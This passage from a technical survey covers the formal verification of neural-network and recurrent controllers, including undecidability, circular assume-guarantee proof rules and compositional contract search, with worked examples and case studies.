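- For one with two layers of 16 neurons, it proved the property for every ε, in 5 to 12 seconds.
- For one with a single layer of 32 neurons, it proved the strictest limit, π/40, in 41 seconds, but found no invariant for the three looser limits. Two of those searches ran out of time at 10,000 seconds.

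The paper describes these as the first proofs without a time limit for recurrent controllers, but some of them are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. A pole that never leans past π/40 never leans past π/10 either, so the one proof for the 32-neuron controller already covers the looser limits. The forward search doesn't depend on ε, so it should have finished after the same three steps each time. For the two-layer controller, three of the proofs came from the backward search after a single step. That would be impossible if the search started from the whole track, since a cart 4.8 units from the centre can't get within 1 unit of it in one step. The implementation may differ from the description, for instance by starting from a smaller set.

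Checking that a timestep preserves an invariant can be slow, and it took 85% of RnnVerify's running time. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) splits this check into smaller queries, each suited to a different tool. In its case studies, checks that had taken hours or timed out finished in seconds, but the user still has to supply the invariant. Lin and Hong prove robustness by splitting every interval that crosses zero, so that each branch treats every ReLU exactly. The same splitting could make preservation checks more precise.

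### Lassos

Some properties require something good to happen eventually, such as a pendulum reaching the upright position. A finite run alone can't disprove such a property, because the pendulum might still get there later. But if a run returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, it can repeat the same loop forever. Such a run is called a lasso, after its shape. The repeated state must include both the network's hidden state and the environment's state, since otherwise the network might act differently the second time.

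For each number of steps, Hosseini and colleagues compute the set of states a run can be in if it has not yet reached the goal. Their algorithm reports a lasso as soon as two of these sets overlap. This test is too weak, because the shared state may belong to two different runs. Suppose a cart starts anywhere in [0, 1], moves right by 1 at every step and has to reach 10. After one step it is in [1, 2]. Both intervals contain 1, so the algorithm reports a lasso, but every run reaches 10 within ten steps.

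The mistake is simple to fix in a MILP that already has variables for every timestep, by requiring the states at two timesteps of the same run to be equal. The same mistake could occur in the published experiment, which used a pendulum with an uncertain starting position. Three of the experiment's 12 queries ran out of time. Any violations found by this test need to be checked again, unless the team's code is stricter than the published algorithm.

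### Why no algorithm can settle every case

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that verification without a time limit is undecidable for the systems they study, because a recurrent network can simulate any computer program.

A program needs unlimited memory, but a network has a fixed number of neurons. We can get around this by storing a whole list of digits in a single number. If a neuron holds 0.311, we can add a 3 at the front by dividing by 10 and adding 0.3, which gives 0.3311. To remove the 3, we multiply by 10 and subtract 3. Lists that change only at the front are called stacks, and two of them are enough to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the number of neurons required grows only linearly with the size of the machine.

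*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) describes such a network in which one neuron reaches the value 1 if and only if the simulated machine halts. Hosseini and colleagues place such a network in a trivial environment that copies its actions. The property "this neuron eventually exceeds c", for some c between 0 and 1, then holds exactly when the machine halts. A verifier that could always decide this property would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that, by the same argument, no algorithm can decide in general whether two recurrent language models are equivalent.

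In the full version of their paper, Hosseini and colleagues also point out an error in an earlier proof of a similar theorem for networks without memory. That proof relies on using ReLUs to build a function with a jump, which is impossible because ReLUs are continuous and combining them in this way always gives a continuous function.

Because the simulating network has only one possible run, the theorem implies that "the neuron never exceeds c" is undecidable too. Suppose every true property of this kind had an invariant made of finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients. A computer could then check every candidate invariant in turn while also searching for violations at longer and longer horizons. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would make the problem decidable. So some safe networks have no such invariant, whatever template is used to search for one.

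Despite the theorem, verification over a fixed number of timesteps remains decidable. A sound method can still prove many properties if it is allowed to answer "unknown" sometimes, and there may be an algorithm that always succeeds on a restricted class of networks. Trained networks may also be much easier to verify than ones built to simulate a computer.

The proof also needs exact arithmetic, because the stored numbers can have any number of digits. A real network with 16 hidden neurons, each stored in 32 bits, has at most 2^512 hidden states. If its environment also has finitely many states, verification is decidable in principle, but there are far too many states to check one by one.

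## Circular assume-guarantee rules for components that depend on each other

An inductive invariant for a large system has to describe all its parts together. If the system has several modules, we may prefer to verify them one at a time, with a contract for each. But modules in a loop depend on each other, so the proof of each module's contract assumes a guarantee about another module that we have not yet proved.

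### Why the sequential rule cannot start

Take two recurrent modules, A and B, with one neuron each:

a_(t+1) = max(0, 0.5 b_t + x_t)
b_(t+1) = max(0, 0.5 a_t)

Both neurons start at 0, and every input x_t lies in [0, 1]. We want to prove that a never exceeds 4/3 and that b never exceeds 2/3. Each module has a contract that is easy to check:

- If b_t ≤ 2/3, then a_(t+1) ≤ 0.5 × 2/3 + 1 = 4/3.
- If a_t ≤ 4/3, then b_(t+1) ≤ 0.5 × 4/3 = 2/3.

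The sequential rule works along a chain, so it needs a first contract whose assumption we know to be true. Here A and B each assume what the other guarantees, so neither contract can come first. We can't drop one of the assumptions, because we can't bound a without a bound on b, or b without a bound on a. Cutting the proof between timesteps would work for a fixed number of steps, but each extra step would need its own checks.

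Engineers can't always avoid such loops. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives the example of the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant computer networks. The computers need to agree on which of them are working in order to synchronise their clocks, but reaching that agreement requires synchronised clocks. The loop disappears once we take time into account, because synchronisation in round t depends on the agreement reached in round t − 1, which depends on synchronisation in round t − 2, and so on back to the start.

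### The circular rule and its proof

Let P be a condition on A's output and Q a condition on B's output. The circular rule has three premises:

1. P and Q both hold at step 0.
2. For every later step t, if Q has held at every step before t, then P holds at step t.
3. For every later step t, if P has held at every step before t, then Q holds at step t.

The premises imply that P and Q hold at every step. Premise 2 concerns only module A and its external inputs, and premise 3 concerns only module B, so a verifier can check them separately.

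To prove the rule, suppose that P or Q fails at some step, and let t be the first such step. By premise 1, t is not 0. Both conditions hold at every step before t, so P holds at t by premise 2, and Q holds at t by premise 3. This contradicts the choice of t, so neither condition ever fails.

The proof relies on three conditions. One is that the guarantees hold initially, since otherwise the first failure could be at step 0. If b started at 10 instead of 0, both contracts would still be true, but a_1 would be at least 5.

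The rule also requires each guarantee to depend only on earlier steps. If P at step t needed Q at step t, and Q at step t needed P at step t, we could not establish either first. This condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because one delay in the loop is enough. Suppose B reads A's new output instead of its previous one, so b_(t+1) = max(0, 0.5 a_(t+1)). At each step we can then prove the bound on a first and use it to prove the bound on b. Without any delay the argument fails, as a later section shows for equilibrium networks.

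The last condition is that each guarantee is a safety property, meaning that if it fails, it fails at a definite step. An upper bound on a neuron's value is a safety property because it fails at the first step where the value exceeds the bound. The claim that a neuron eventually reaches 1 is not a safety property, so the proof would have no first failure to pick.

The two modules satisfy all three conditions, so their bounds hold forever. They are also as tight as possible. If every input is 1, the values are:

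| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.3125 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

They get closer and closer to 4/3 and 2/3 without reaching them.

The bounds in a circular proof have to be true, and each one also has to follow from the others. The looser pair a ≤ 2 and b ≤ 1 works because b ≤ 1 gives a ≤ 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5, which is below 2, and a ≤ 2 gives b ≤ 0.5 × 2 = 1. The pair a ≤ 4/3 and b ≤ 1 is also true, but it doesn't work because b = 1 and an input of 1 would give a = 1.5, which is above 4/3.

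### Smaller queries but no new truths

The bounds a ≤ 4/3 and b ≤ 2/3 together form an inductive invariant of the whole system, so the methods of the previous section could have proved the same result without contracts.

The circular rule makes queries smaller. If A and B had 16 undecided ReLUs each, a query about the whole system could involve 2^32 combinations of modes, while two separate queries involve at most 2 × 2^16 = 2^17. A good verifier might find this split by itself when both connections have a delay, because B's ReLUs then have no effect on A's next output. The split is harder to find when B reads A's new output, because the ReLUs of both modules then lie on the same path. Contracts also make it easier to change one module, since someone who retrains B only has to check B's contract again.

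RnnVerify's bounds for neurons in the same layer form a circular proof of this kind, with single neurons as the components. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, the proof is sound because both neurons start at 0, each new value depends only on old values and the current input, and the bounds are safety properties.

More generally, *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) shows a straightforward way to turn a circular proof into a non-circular one, and vice versa.

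Separate contracts can prove less than a joint invariant. If we treat the two numbers p and q in the previous section's rotating state as components and give each an upper and a lower bound, the bounds form a box. No box is an invariant for that state, so we can never prove the bounds from each other. The octagon that is an invariant limits p and q jointly, which separate conditions on p and q cannot do.

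### From message passing to reactive modules

Computer scientists developed these rules for software and hardware long before anyone verified neural networks. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, studied processes that communicate only by sending messages. They described each process by an assumption about its environment and a guarantee about its own behavior, similar to the preconditions and postconditions of an ordinary program. The process must keep its guarantee up to the current point in the run as long as its environment has respected the assumption up to the previous point. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, call this the earliest result they know of that can handle circular dependencies between safety properties.

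Cliff Jones developed his rely-guarantee method at about the same time, in a 1981 thesis at Oxford, for programs that can interfere with each other through shared variables. A program's rely condition limits the changes other programs may make to the shared variables, and its guarantee condition limits the changes the program itself makes.

An example from Abadi and Lamport shows why a program needs such conditions. Two programs compute the greatest common divisor of a and b. One replaces a with a − b whenever a > b, and the other replaces b with b − a whenever b > a. If a starts at 12 and b at 8, a becomes 4, then b becomes 4, which is the answer. Suppose the first program copies b into a private variable before subtracting. If b changed between the two steps, the program would subtract an outdated number, so it relies on b staying the same while a > b. The second program guarantees this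 because it changes b only when b > a. In the same way, the second program relies on the first to leave a unchanged while b > a.

Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, had already stated a general principle that does not depend on any programming language. Suppose a system has several components and operates in an environment that satisfies an assumption E. To show that the system guarantees M, we check that:

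- each component keeps its guarantee if its own assumption holds
- E and the components' guarantees together imply every component's assumption
- the components' guarantees together imply M.

This reasoning is provably valid if all the assumptions are safety properties and a few technical conditions hold. The guarantees can include other kinds of properties.

The 1993 paper wrote a contract as an ordinary implication about the whole run: if the assumption always holds, then so does the guarantee. Logic alone can't derive the guarantees of two mutually dependent components from such implications, because both implications can hold when both guarantees fail. For example, in a run of our two modules where a is 5 at step 1 and b is 3 at step 2, the implication "if b never exceeds 2/3, then a never exceeds 4/3" is true because b exceeds 2/3. The reverse implication is also true because a exceeds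 4/3. The paper rules out such runs with an extra argument based on which component is responsible for each change.

In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport replaced the implication with the stronger requirement that if the assumption holds for the first n states of a run, the guarantee must hold for the first n + 1. For n = 0, this means the guarantee must hold in the first state whatever the environment does. The run above now breaks A's contract, because a violated the guarantee at step 1 although b was still within its bound at step 0. The new contract therefore includes both the initial condition and the delay that the circular proof needs.

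The stronger form doesn't make a component harder to build. To satisfy the weaker form but not the stronger one, a component would have to break its guarantee first and rely on the environment to break the assumption later, which no component can predict.

In their main example, they join two queues, each with room for N values, and prove that the pair behaves like one queue with room for 2N + 1, because the channel between them holds one more value. Each queue relies on its neighbours to wait for an acknowledgement before sending the next value. The proof also had to assume that different components never change their outputs at the same moment, because the specification of the large queue did not allow simultaneous changes. Recurrent modules normally update together, so their specifications have to allow simultaneous changes from the start.

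Lamport later doubted that such proofs were worthwhile. His note *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* (1997) argues that reasoning about components separately is of little use once the underlying mathematics is made explicit. This is consistent with the fact that the circular rule proves nothing new. However, Namjoshi and Trefler point out that checking a whole system is sometimes infeasible, and that automated tools can greatly reduce computation by checking individual processes without exploring the system's combined states. For neural networks, saving computation probably matters more than Lamport's objection, because the worst-case time for an exact check grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

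*Reactive Modules* (Alur and Henzinger, 1999) gives the version of the rule that best suits recurrent networks. Its modules run in rounds, and every variable has an old and a new value in each round. A new value may depend on old values and on new values computed earlier in the same round. The dependencies between new values must not form a cycle, so every loop contains a delay.

In this version, the guarantees are themselves modules, usually much simpler than the real ones. For our example, a module A′ could output any number from 0 to 4/3 at each step, and a module B′ any number from 0 to 2/3. One module implements another if the simpler one could also have produced everything it does. The rule is:

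if A with B′ implements A′, and A′ with B implements B′, then A with B implements A′ with B′

Alur and Henzinger prove it by induction on the length of the run, and within each round they go through the variables in the order they are updated.

The proof also requires that a module can always continue, whatever inputs it receives. Suppose B′ stopped whenever a exceeded 4/3. Then A combined with B′ could never complete a step with a above 4/3, so even a faulty A that always outputs 5 would pass its check. A neural network produces an output for every input, so it can't cause this problem. A model of the network's environment might, if its constraints leave no possible next state after some actions.

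*A Hypergraph-based Formalization of Hierarchical Reactive Modules and a Compositional Verification Method* (Ishii, 2024) reports that few people use this theory in practice, partly because it has too few automated tools. Ishii's method checks the contracts with a model checker, a program that examines all possible runs of a system. In one example, a counter adds its input to a running total and outputs the result, and a second module feeds that output back to the counter one round later. The counter's output is never negative if its input is never negative, and the delayed input is never negative if the output has never been negative. If the delayed input also starts at 0 or above, the circular rule shows that the output is never negative.

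Unlike our module A, the counter has its own memory. To check its contract, we also need to know that the stored total is never negative. This is an invariant of the counter alone, and the other module's proof doesn't have to mention it. The invariant for the whole system combines the guarantees with any internal invariants the modules need.

### When "eventually" proves something false

A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, as the pendulum property in the previous section does. A finite part of a run can violate a safety property but not a liveness property.

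Abadi and Lamport show what goes wrong with two processes that copy each other. In timesteps, they are

c_(t+1) = d_t
d_(t+1) = c_t

and both values start at 0. If d has always been 0, then c is 0 at the next step, and the reverse. The circular rule proves that both values are always 0, which is true.

The circular rule fails if we replace "is always 0" with "eventually equals 1". Both contracts are still true: if d equals 1 at some step, c equals 1 one step later, and the same holds with c and d exchanged. Circular reasoning would conclude that both values eventually equal 1, but they stay at 0 forever because each can become 1 only after the other does. The rule's proof doesn't apply because there is no step at which "c eventually equals 1" first becomes false.

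One remedy is to add a deadline. "c equals 1 within five steps" is a safety property, because we know after five steps whether it has failed. The false proof no longer works, because the contract with the same deadline on both sides is false. If d first equals 1 at step 5, c doesn't equal 1 until step 6. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* uses a deadline in its main example, where a car has to stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red.

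Sometimes there is no natural deadline, or nobody knows one. Abadi and Lamport describe two early proof rules for liveness from the 1980s. Amir Pnueli's rule required the user to supply an explicit induction, and Eugene Stark's required extra assertions that break the circle.

Ken McMillan had already worked on circular proofs for hardware. McMillan (1997), in *A compositional rule for hardware design refinement*, presented a way to develop a verified circuit through many small local changes. McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, then extended the technique to "eventually" properties. The idea is to prove a separate claim for each time t, and to let the claim itself refer to the future. For the copying processes, the claims are:

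C(t): c equals 1 at step t or later
D(t): d equals 1 at step t or later

When we prove C(t), we may assume D only for times up to t − 1. The induction relies only on the fact that if C(t) is false for some t, there is a first such t. This holds even though we could never observe C(t) failing, since that would mean watching the run forever.

For t ≥ 1, C(t) follows from D(t − 1), because c copies d one step later. But there is no time before 0, so we would have to prove C(0) without assuming anything about d. That is impossible, because c starts at 0 and stays there if d never changes. So McMillan's rule rejects the false proof.

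If c starts at 1 and d at 0, C(0) is true. We can prove D(t) from C(t), because d copies c one step later, and C(t) from D(t − 1) as before. The circular proof now succeeds, and its conclusion is right because the two values swap at every step, so each equals 1 every other step. The cycle of assumptions contains one delay, from D(t − 1) to C(t). McMillan's rule requires at least one delay in every cycle when the number of claims is finite.

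A model checker can verify each step of such a proof as a formula in temporal logic. The formula Q U R means that R holds at some time and Q holds at every time before it. To check that P holds at each time t if Q has held up to t − 1, we verify

not (Q U (not P))

This formula requires P to hold at time t if Q held at every earlier time. There are no times before time 0, so P must hold at the start.

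McMillan used the rule on a processor design based on Tomasulo's algorithm, which executes instructions in a different order from the program. An instruction waits in a slot until its operands, the values it works on, are available. Some of these may be results of earlier instructions. To prove that operands eventually arrive, we have to assume that earlier instructions eventually finish, and to prove that instructions finish, we have to assume that their operands arrive.

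The delay comes from the order in which instructions enter the processor. An instruction that produces a value enters at least one time unit before the instruction that uses it. So to prove that an instruction entering at time t eventually finishes, it is enough to assume that all instructions that entered by time t − 1 eventually finish. The proof also assumes that the circuits that allocate the processor's resources treat competing requests fairly. Using symmetry and other simplifications, McMillan reduced the proof to five model-checking problems with at most 20 state variables each. Checking them took 3.2 seconds on a 1990s desktop processor, and the proof covers designs with any number of registers, waiting slots and execution units.

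Rushby says the paper only sketches why the rule is sound, so he checked it with PVS, a program for developing and verifying mathematical proofs. His proof, again an induction over time, confirms that the rule is sound in about ten lines. His team's first attempt had been long and difficult, and other groups had apparently spent months on a similar project without success. The rule is incomplete, however, so some correct systems cannot be proved correct with it.

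## Finding assumptions for coupled components and neural feedback loops

The circular rule specifies how to combine contracts, but not how to find them. A search for contracts can fail even when the property is true, because the chosen kind of contract may be unable to express what the proof requires.

### A true property that intervals cannot prove

Take the rotating state from earlier sections, with p and q as the outputs of two modules, P and Q:

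p_(t+1) = (p_t − q_t) / √2
q_(t+1) = (p_t + q_t) / √2

If p starts at 1 and q at 0, the point (p, q) never leaves the circle of radius 1, so both stay between −1 and 1. Separate bounds on p and q cannot prove this, as noted in the previous section.

To see why, suppose that each contract can only state an interval, |p| ≤ α for P and |q| ≤ β for Q. In the worst case p is α and q is −β, which makes the new p equal to (α + β)/√2. P's contract holds only if this is at most α. By the same argument, Q's contract holds only if (α + β)/√2 is at most β. Adding the two conditions gives

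√2 (α + β) ≤ α + β

which is possible only if α and β are both 0.

Intervals that are not centred on zero don't help. If the intervals have widths w_p and w_q, the new p and the new q each range over an interval of width (w_p + w_q)/√2. The same addition shows that both widths must be 0, and the only point that the rotation leaves in place is the origin.

The intervals fail because they allow states that the real system never reaches, such as p = 1 and q = −1.

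### Auxiliary assertions

Stronger contracts can prove the property. Module Q can guarantee |q_(t+1)| ≤ |p_t + q_t|/√2 without assuming anything about P. Likewise, P can guarantee |p_(t+1)| ≤ |p_t − q_t|/√2. Squaring both inequalities and adding them gives p_(t+1)² + q_(t+1)² ≤ p_t² + q_t². So p² + q² never increases, and since it starts at 1, p and q stay between −1 and 1. These guarantees are auxiliary assertions, statements that the proof needs but that we don't want to prove for their own sake.

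In *On the completeness of compositional reasoning methods*, Namjoshi and Trefler show that a well-known circular rule is incomplete because it doesn't allow such assertions. In their example, two programs pass four tokens around a circle. The first program has the places l1 and r1, the second has l2 and r2, and every place starts with a token. At each step, each token moves to the next place in the circle, from l1 to r1 to l2 to r2 and back to l1. We want to prove that l1 and l2 always hold a token.

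This is obviously true, but the contract "if l2 has held a token so far, so does l1" fails because the first program takes its next token from r2, which the contract doesn't mention. Once we add the assertions that r1 and r2 always hold a token, every check succeeds. Strengthening a property until it becomes an inductive invariant works the same way.

Their new rule lets the user choose an auxiliary assertion for each component. To prove that g1 and g2 always hold for the components M1 and M2, we pick assertions h1 and h2 and check two conditions at every step t:

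- If g2 and h2 held at all earlier steps, M1 ensures h1 at step t, and also g1 if h2 holds at step t.
- If g1 and h1 held at all earlier steps, M2 ensures h2 at step t, and also g2 if h1 holds at step t.

The rule is sound because the earlier steps establish h1 and h2, which are then used to establish g1 and g2. It is also complete, meaning that every true property of this form can be proved with some choice of h1 and h2. If the outside assumptions concern only variables that both components share, h1 and h2 need to mention only shared variables too.

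The assertions can be hard to find even though the proof rule is complete. In the completeness proof, Namjoshi and Trefler choose h1 to be a full description of what M1 can do at its interface with M2, and this description can be as complicated as M1 itself. For two recurrent modules with 16 hidden neurons each that exchange only two numbers, the assertions need not mention the hidden neurons, but they may have to refer to the whole history of the two numbers, because the hidden neurons' values can depend on all of it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a verifier can check the assertions. As explained earlier, some safe networks have no invariant made of finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients, whichever proof rule is used.

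The rule also handles some "eventually" properties that Abadi and Lamport's rule can't. In one example, a program keeps copying y into x, and we want to prove that x is true infinitely often, which requires assuming the same about y. Abadi and Lamport's rule derives assumptions only from the safety part of each guarantee, and "y is true infinitely often" has no safety part. In the new rule, this statement can serve as h2.

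### Why compositional circular rules leave gaps

*Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) seems to contradict this result only because the two papers mean different things by "complete".

Maier describes a system by the set of behaviors it allows. Two systems together allow the behaviors that both allow, and a system satisfies a property if all its behaviors do. The simplest circular rule would be:

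from "S1 satisfies P1 if P2 holds" and "S2 satisfies P2 if P1 holds", infer that S1 and S2 together satisfy P1 and P2

This is unsound. If S1 and S2 allow everything and P1 and P2 are the same property, both premises are true but the conclusion can be false. Every sound version therefore needs a side condition, such as a delay in every loop.

Maier calls a rule complete if its side condition is true whenever its premises and conclusion are true, so the condition never blocks a correct proof. He calls a rule compositional if we never have to examine both systems together. The side condition may then use only finitely many yes-or-no tests, each involving only one system and the properties.

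A small example shows why no sound circular rule can have both qualities. Two systems share a whole number v. S1 allows v to be 0 or i, and S2 allows 0 or j, where i and j are positive. Both properties are "v = 0". The premises are always true, because each one assumes v = 0. The conclusion is true if i and j differ, since 0 is then the only value both systems allow, but it is false if i = j.

So the side condition has to accept every pair with i ≠ j and reject every pair with i = j. Suppose it uses r tests on S1. These have at most 2^r combinations of results, so among 2^r + 1 values of i, two, say 3 and 7, must give the same results. The side condition then gives the same result for i = 3, j = 7 as for i = 7, j = 7, although it has to accept the first pair and reject the second.

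The argument needs infinitely many systems in which every pair shares the same set of behaviors, just as any two of the sets {0, 1}, {0, 2}, {0, 3}, ... share only 0. Maier shows that such systems exist in the usual models that represent systems as sets of runs. They would not exist if all systems and properties formed a single chain, each contained in the next.

Maier's definition of completeness takes all the properties in the premises as given. Namjoshi and Trefler call a rule complete if every true conclusion can be proved with some choice of auxiliary assertions. For a rule without auxiliary assertions, their kind of completeness implies Maier's, so his theorem rules out both. Their own rule can still be complete in their sense because it has the auxiliary assertions h1 and h2. In the example, "v is 0 or i" and "v is 0 or j" are suitable assertions, and together they imply v = 0 exactly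 when i and j differ. As Maier points out, every sound, compositional circular rule that is complete in their sense must use auxiliary assertions. The components become simpler to check, but finding a proof becomes harder.

### Searching for contracts automatically

For a long time, tools could construct assumptions automatically only for rules without circularity. Elkader, Grumberg, Păsăreanu and Shoham extended this to a sound and complete circular rule for finite-state components. Their algorithm repeats a few steps:

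1. It proposes a guarantee for each component.
2. It checks each component's contract, and whether the guarantees together imply the property.
3. If a check fails, it examines the counterexample. If the whole system can really behave that way and violates the property, the search ends.
4. Otherwise, it turns the counterexample into a constraint on the guarantees, for example that one of them must allow a certain run. A SAT solver, a program that solves logical constraints, then looks for the smallest guarantees that satisfy all the constraints so far.

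A constraint can involve both guarantees at once, which matters because loosening one guarantee can break the proof of the other. In the experiments, the circular rule generally needed smaller assumptions than non-circular methods, and the search was much faster on the larger examples.

Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, use contracts to divide the search for an invariant. They split the system into components, give each component a contract and search for a local invariant that proves the contract. Together, the local invariants form an invariant of the whole system. Each local search can use an existing tool, and only one component's steps have to preserve the invariant it finds.

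The running example is a protocol for database transactions. Several resource managers each report when they are prepared to commit, and a transaction manager then tells them all to commit or all to abort. No two resource managers may disagree on the outcome. The resource managers can guarantee this if they assume that no commit comes before everyone is prepared, and that commits and aborts never both occur. The transaction manager's own rules ensure both conditions. With these contracts, the proof is a chain, since the transaction manager doesn't have to assume anything in return.

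Dardik and Kang tested the method on the full version of this protocol and on an industrial protocol used at MongoDB, a database company. They report that no existing automatic technique can find an invariant for the MongoDB protocol. Their method found one semi-automatically, with some human help. Both case studies concern discrete protocols, so they provide little evidence of how such a search would perform on networks with real-valued neurons.

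### When interval contracts exist

With real-valued bounds, a search that raises each bound just enough may never finish. This happens with the leaky neuron and with the previous section's two modules, a_(t+1) = max(0, 0.5 b_t + x_t) and b_(t+1) = max(0, 0.5 a_t), with x_t in [0, 1]. Starting from a ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0, the search raises the bound on a to 1, the bound on b to 0.5, the bound on a to 1.25, and so on. The bounds approach 4/3 and 2/3 but never reach them.

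It is better to solve for both bounds together. Suppose that one module satisfies |a_(t+1)| ≤ g1 |b_t| + c1 and the other satisfies |b_(t+1)| ≤ g2 |a_t| + c2. The numbers g1 and g2 are the modules' gains, which limit how much each module can amplify what it receives. The numbers c1 and c2 cover external inputs and biases. The contracts |a| ≤ α and |b| ≤ β are valid if

g1 β + c1 ≤ α
g2 α + c2 ≤ β

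Putting the second condition into the first gives

c1 + g1 c2 ≤ (1 − g1 g2) α

If g1 g2 is below 1, we can divide by 1 − g1 g2, and the smallest solution is

α = (c1 + g1 c2) / (1 − g1 g2)
β = (c2 + g2 c1) / (1 − g1 g2)

If g1 g2 is 1 or more, no finite bounds satisfy both conditions unless c1 + g1 c2 is 0. Control engineers call the requirement g1 g2 < 1 a small-gain condition. For the two modules above, g1 = g2 = 0.5, c1 = 1 and c2 = 0, so α = 1/0.75 = 4/3 and β = 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. The starting values must also lie within the bounds, but when g1 g2 < 1, we can always enlarge the bounds to include them.

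One module may amplify its input as long as the product of g1 and g2 stays below 1. With g1 = 2 and g2 = 0.4, the product is 0.8 and the bounds are α = 5 and β = 2. Raising g2 to 0.5 makes the product 1. In that case, if both neurons compute exactly these sums and every input is 1, a rises by 1 every two steps, so no bound exists.

A module with its own memory may satisfy |a_(t+1)| ≤ r1 |a_t| + g1 |b_t| + c1 for some r1 below 1. Its memory then raises its effective gain from g1 to g1/(1 − r1). In the rotation, r and g are both 1/√2 for each module, so each effective gain is about 2.4. Their product is about 5.8, so the condition fails by a wide margin, although the actual state never grows. Gains measure only sizes, but the rotation stays bounded because the signs of p and q make their contributions cancel.

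With more than two modules, the gains form a matrix. Finite bounds exist if every eigenvalue of this matrix has an absolute value below 1.

We can compute a valid gain for a ReLU network from its weights by finding the largest row sum of absolute weights in each layer and multiplying these sums over all layers. The result may be much too large. For example, a module that computes 0.6 ReLU(b) − 0.6 ReLU(−b) = 0.6 b has a true gain of 0.6, but the weights give 1 × 1.2 = 1.2. For two such modules in a loop, the true product is 0.36 and the estimate is 1.44, so we would wrongly conclude from the estimate that no bounds exist. A better method is to use estimated gains only to propose α and β, and then use a verifier to prove the two contracts directly, with one query per module.

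Some modules have bounded outputs whatever their weights. A module that ends in tanh always outputs numbers between −1 and 1, so it satisfies a contract with a gain of 0. The same is true of an LSTM's hidden state, though its cell state can grow by up to 1 per step. Such networks always have bounds, but the bounds may be too loose to prove the property.

### Perception and braking

Most compositional proofs involving neural networks concern a loop between a network and its environment. They differ mainly in where they cut this loop.

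Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, separate a car's perception network from the rest of the system. In their traffic-light example from the previous section, one contract covers the brakes and the vehicle together and guarantees that the car stops within three seconds if the network reports "red". The other covers the network and guarantees that an image close enough to one of certain reference images gets the same label as that reference image. The feedback between the brakes and the vehicle stays inside the first component, so the rule they use here is not circular.

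One way to find the network's contract is to group training examples that lie close together and share a label. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives this label to every input in the region around the group. In a test on a collision avoidance network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, the verifier proved 125 regions safe against every wrong label and another 52 safe against particular wrong labels.

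The braking example is only an illustration, and nobody carried out its proof on a real perception network. The proof would also hold only for images inside the verified regions. A monitor is meant to detect any other images while the car is driving and switch to a safe action.

### One controller for each part of a track

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, divide the task instead of the system. They simulate a small racing car that must not hit the walls of its track. Four numbers describe the car's state (its position, speed and direction), but its controller receives only 1,081 distance measurements from a laser scanner.

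A track can contain five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. Each kind has its own controller network, a region where the car enters and a region where it leaves. The proof has two parts:

- From any state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region safely within a limited number of steps.
- The exit region of every segment leads into the entry region of every possible next segment.

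Together, these parts show that the car completes any finite sequence of segments, however long. Because each segment is short, a verifier that checks the controller up to a fixed time limit is enough for the first part. The proof restarts from an entry region at each segment, so approximation errors can't build up over the whole track.

The rule combines the sequential rule with an induction over the number of segments, so it is not circular even though the same kind of segment can occur repeatedly. The entry regions therefore act as an invariant that has to hold only where segments meet.

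The car uses another network to recognise which segment it is in. This network can be wrong, for instance when a sharp turn looks like a straight track because its corner is beyond the scanner's range. The proof therefore covers the combined controller, including what happens when it picks the wrong network for the segment.

Ivanov and colleagues also search for the regions automatically. Simulated runs provide examples of states that lead to a crash and states that lead to other states. The algorithm looks for boxes that fit these examples, tries to verify them and collects more examples if verification fails. This applies the basic idea behind the search for circular contracts to a neural controller.

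### Splitting a timestep between network and environment

Zhou and Tripakis, in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, cut each timestep in two to check whether it preserves a given invariant. They look for a condition called a bridge and make two checks:

- If the state satisfies the invariant, the state and the network's action satisfy the bridge.
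- If the state and the action satisfy the bridge, the next state satisfies the invariant.

A neural network verifier runs the first check, and a general-purpose solver runs the second. The checks form a chain within each timestep, and ordinary induction over time handles the feedback between timesteps, so the proof doesn't need a circular rule.

The bridge has to link the action to the state. Suppose a counter s runs from 0 to 3. While s is below 3, the network outputs −1, which makes the environment add 1 to s. When s is 3, the network outputs 1, which makes the environment reset s to 0. A bridge that describes only the action can be no stronger than "the action is −1 or 1". This allows −1 when s is 3, so the check fails because s could become 4. Hosseini and Lomuscio's method for proving that a condition always holds has the same weakness.

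To find a bridge, the tool starts with the whole invariant, which has to be a union of boxes, and computes bounds on the network's actions. If these bounds are too loose, it halves the box along every dimension and tries again on each piece. The bridge is then a list of small boxes, each with its own bounds on the action. If every state in a piece leads out of the invariant, the tool reports that the invariant is not preserved.

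The tests used a point that moves in a two-dimensional maze, with controllers of two layers each. The time limit was one hour:

| Neurons per layer | Whole check | Split check | Splits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 51.6 s | 0.73 s | 12 | preserved |
| 48 | 410.1 s | 0.52 s | 10 | preserved |
| 56 | 1,203.8 s | 0.42 s | 8 | preserved |
| 128 | over the limit | 2.21 s | 64 | not preserved |
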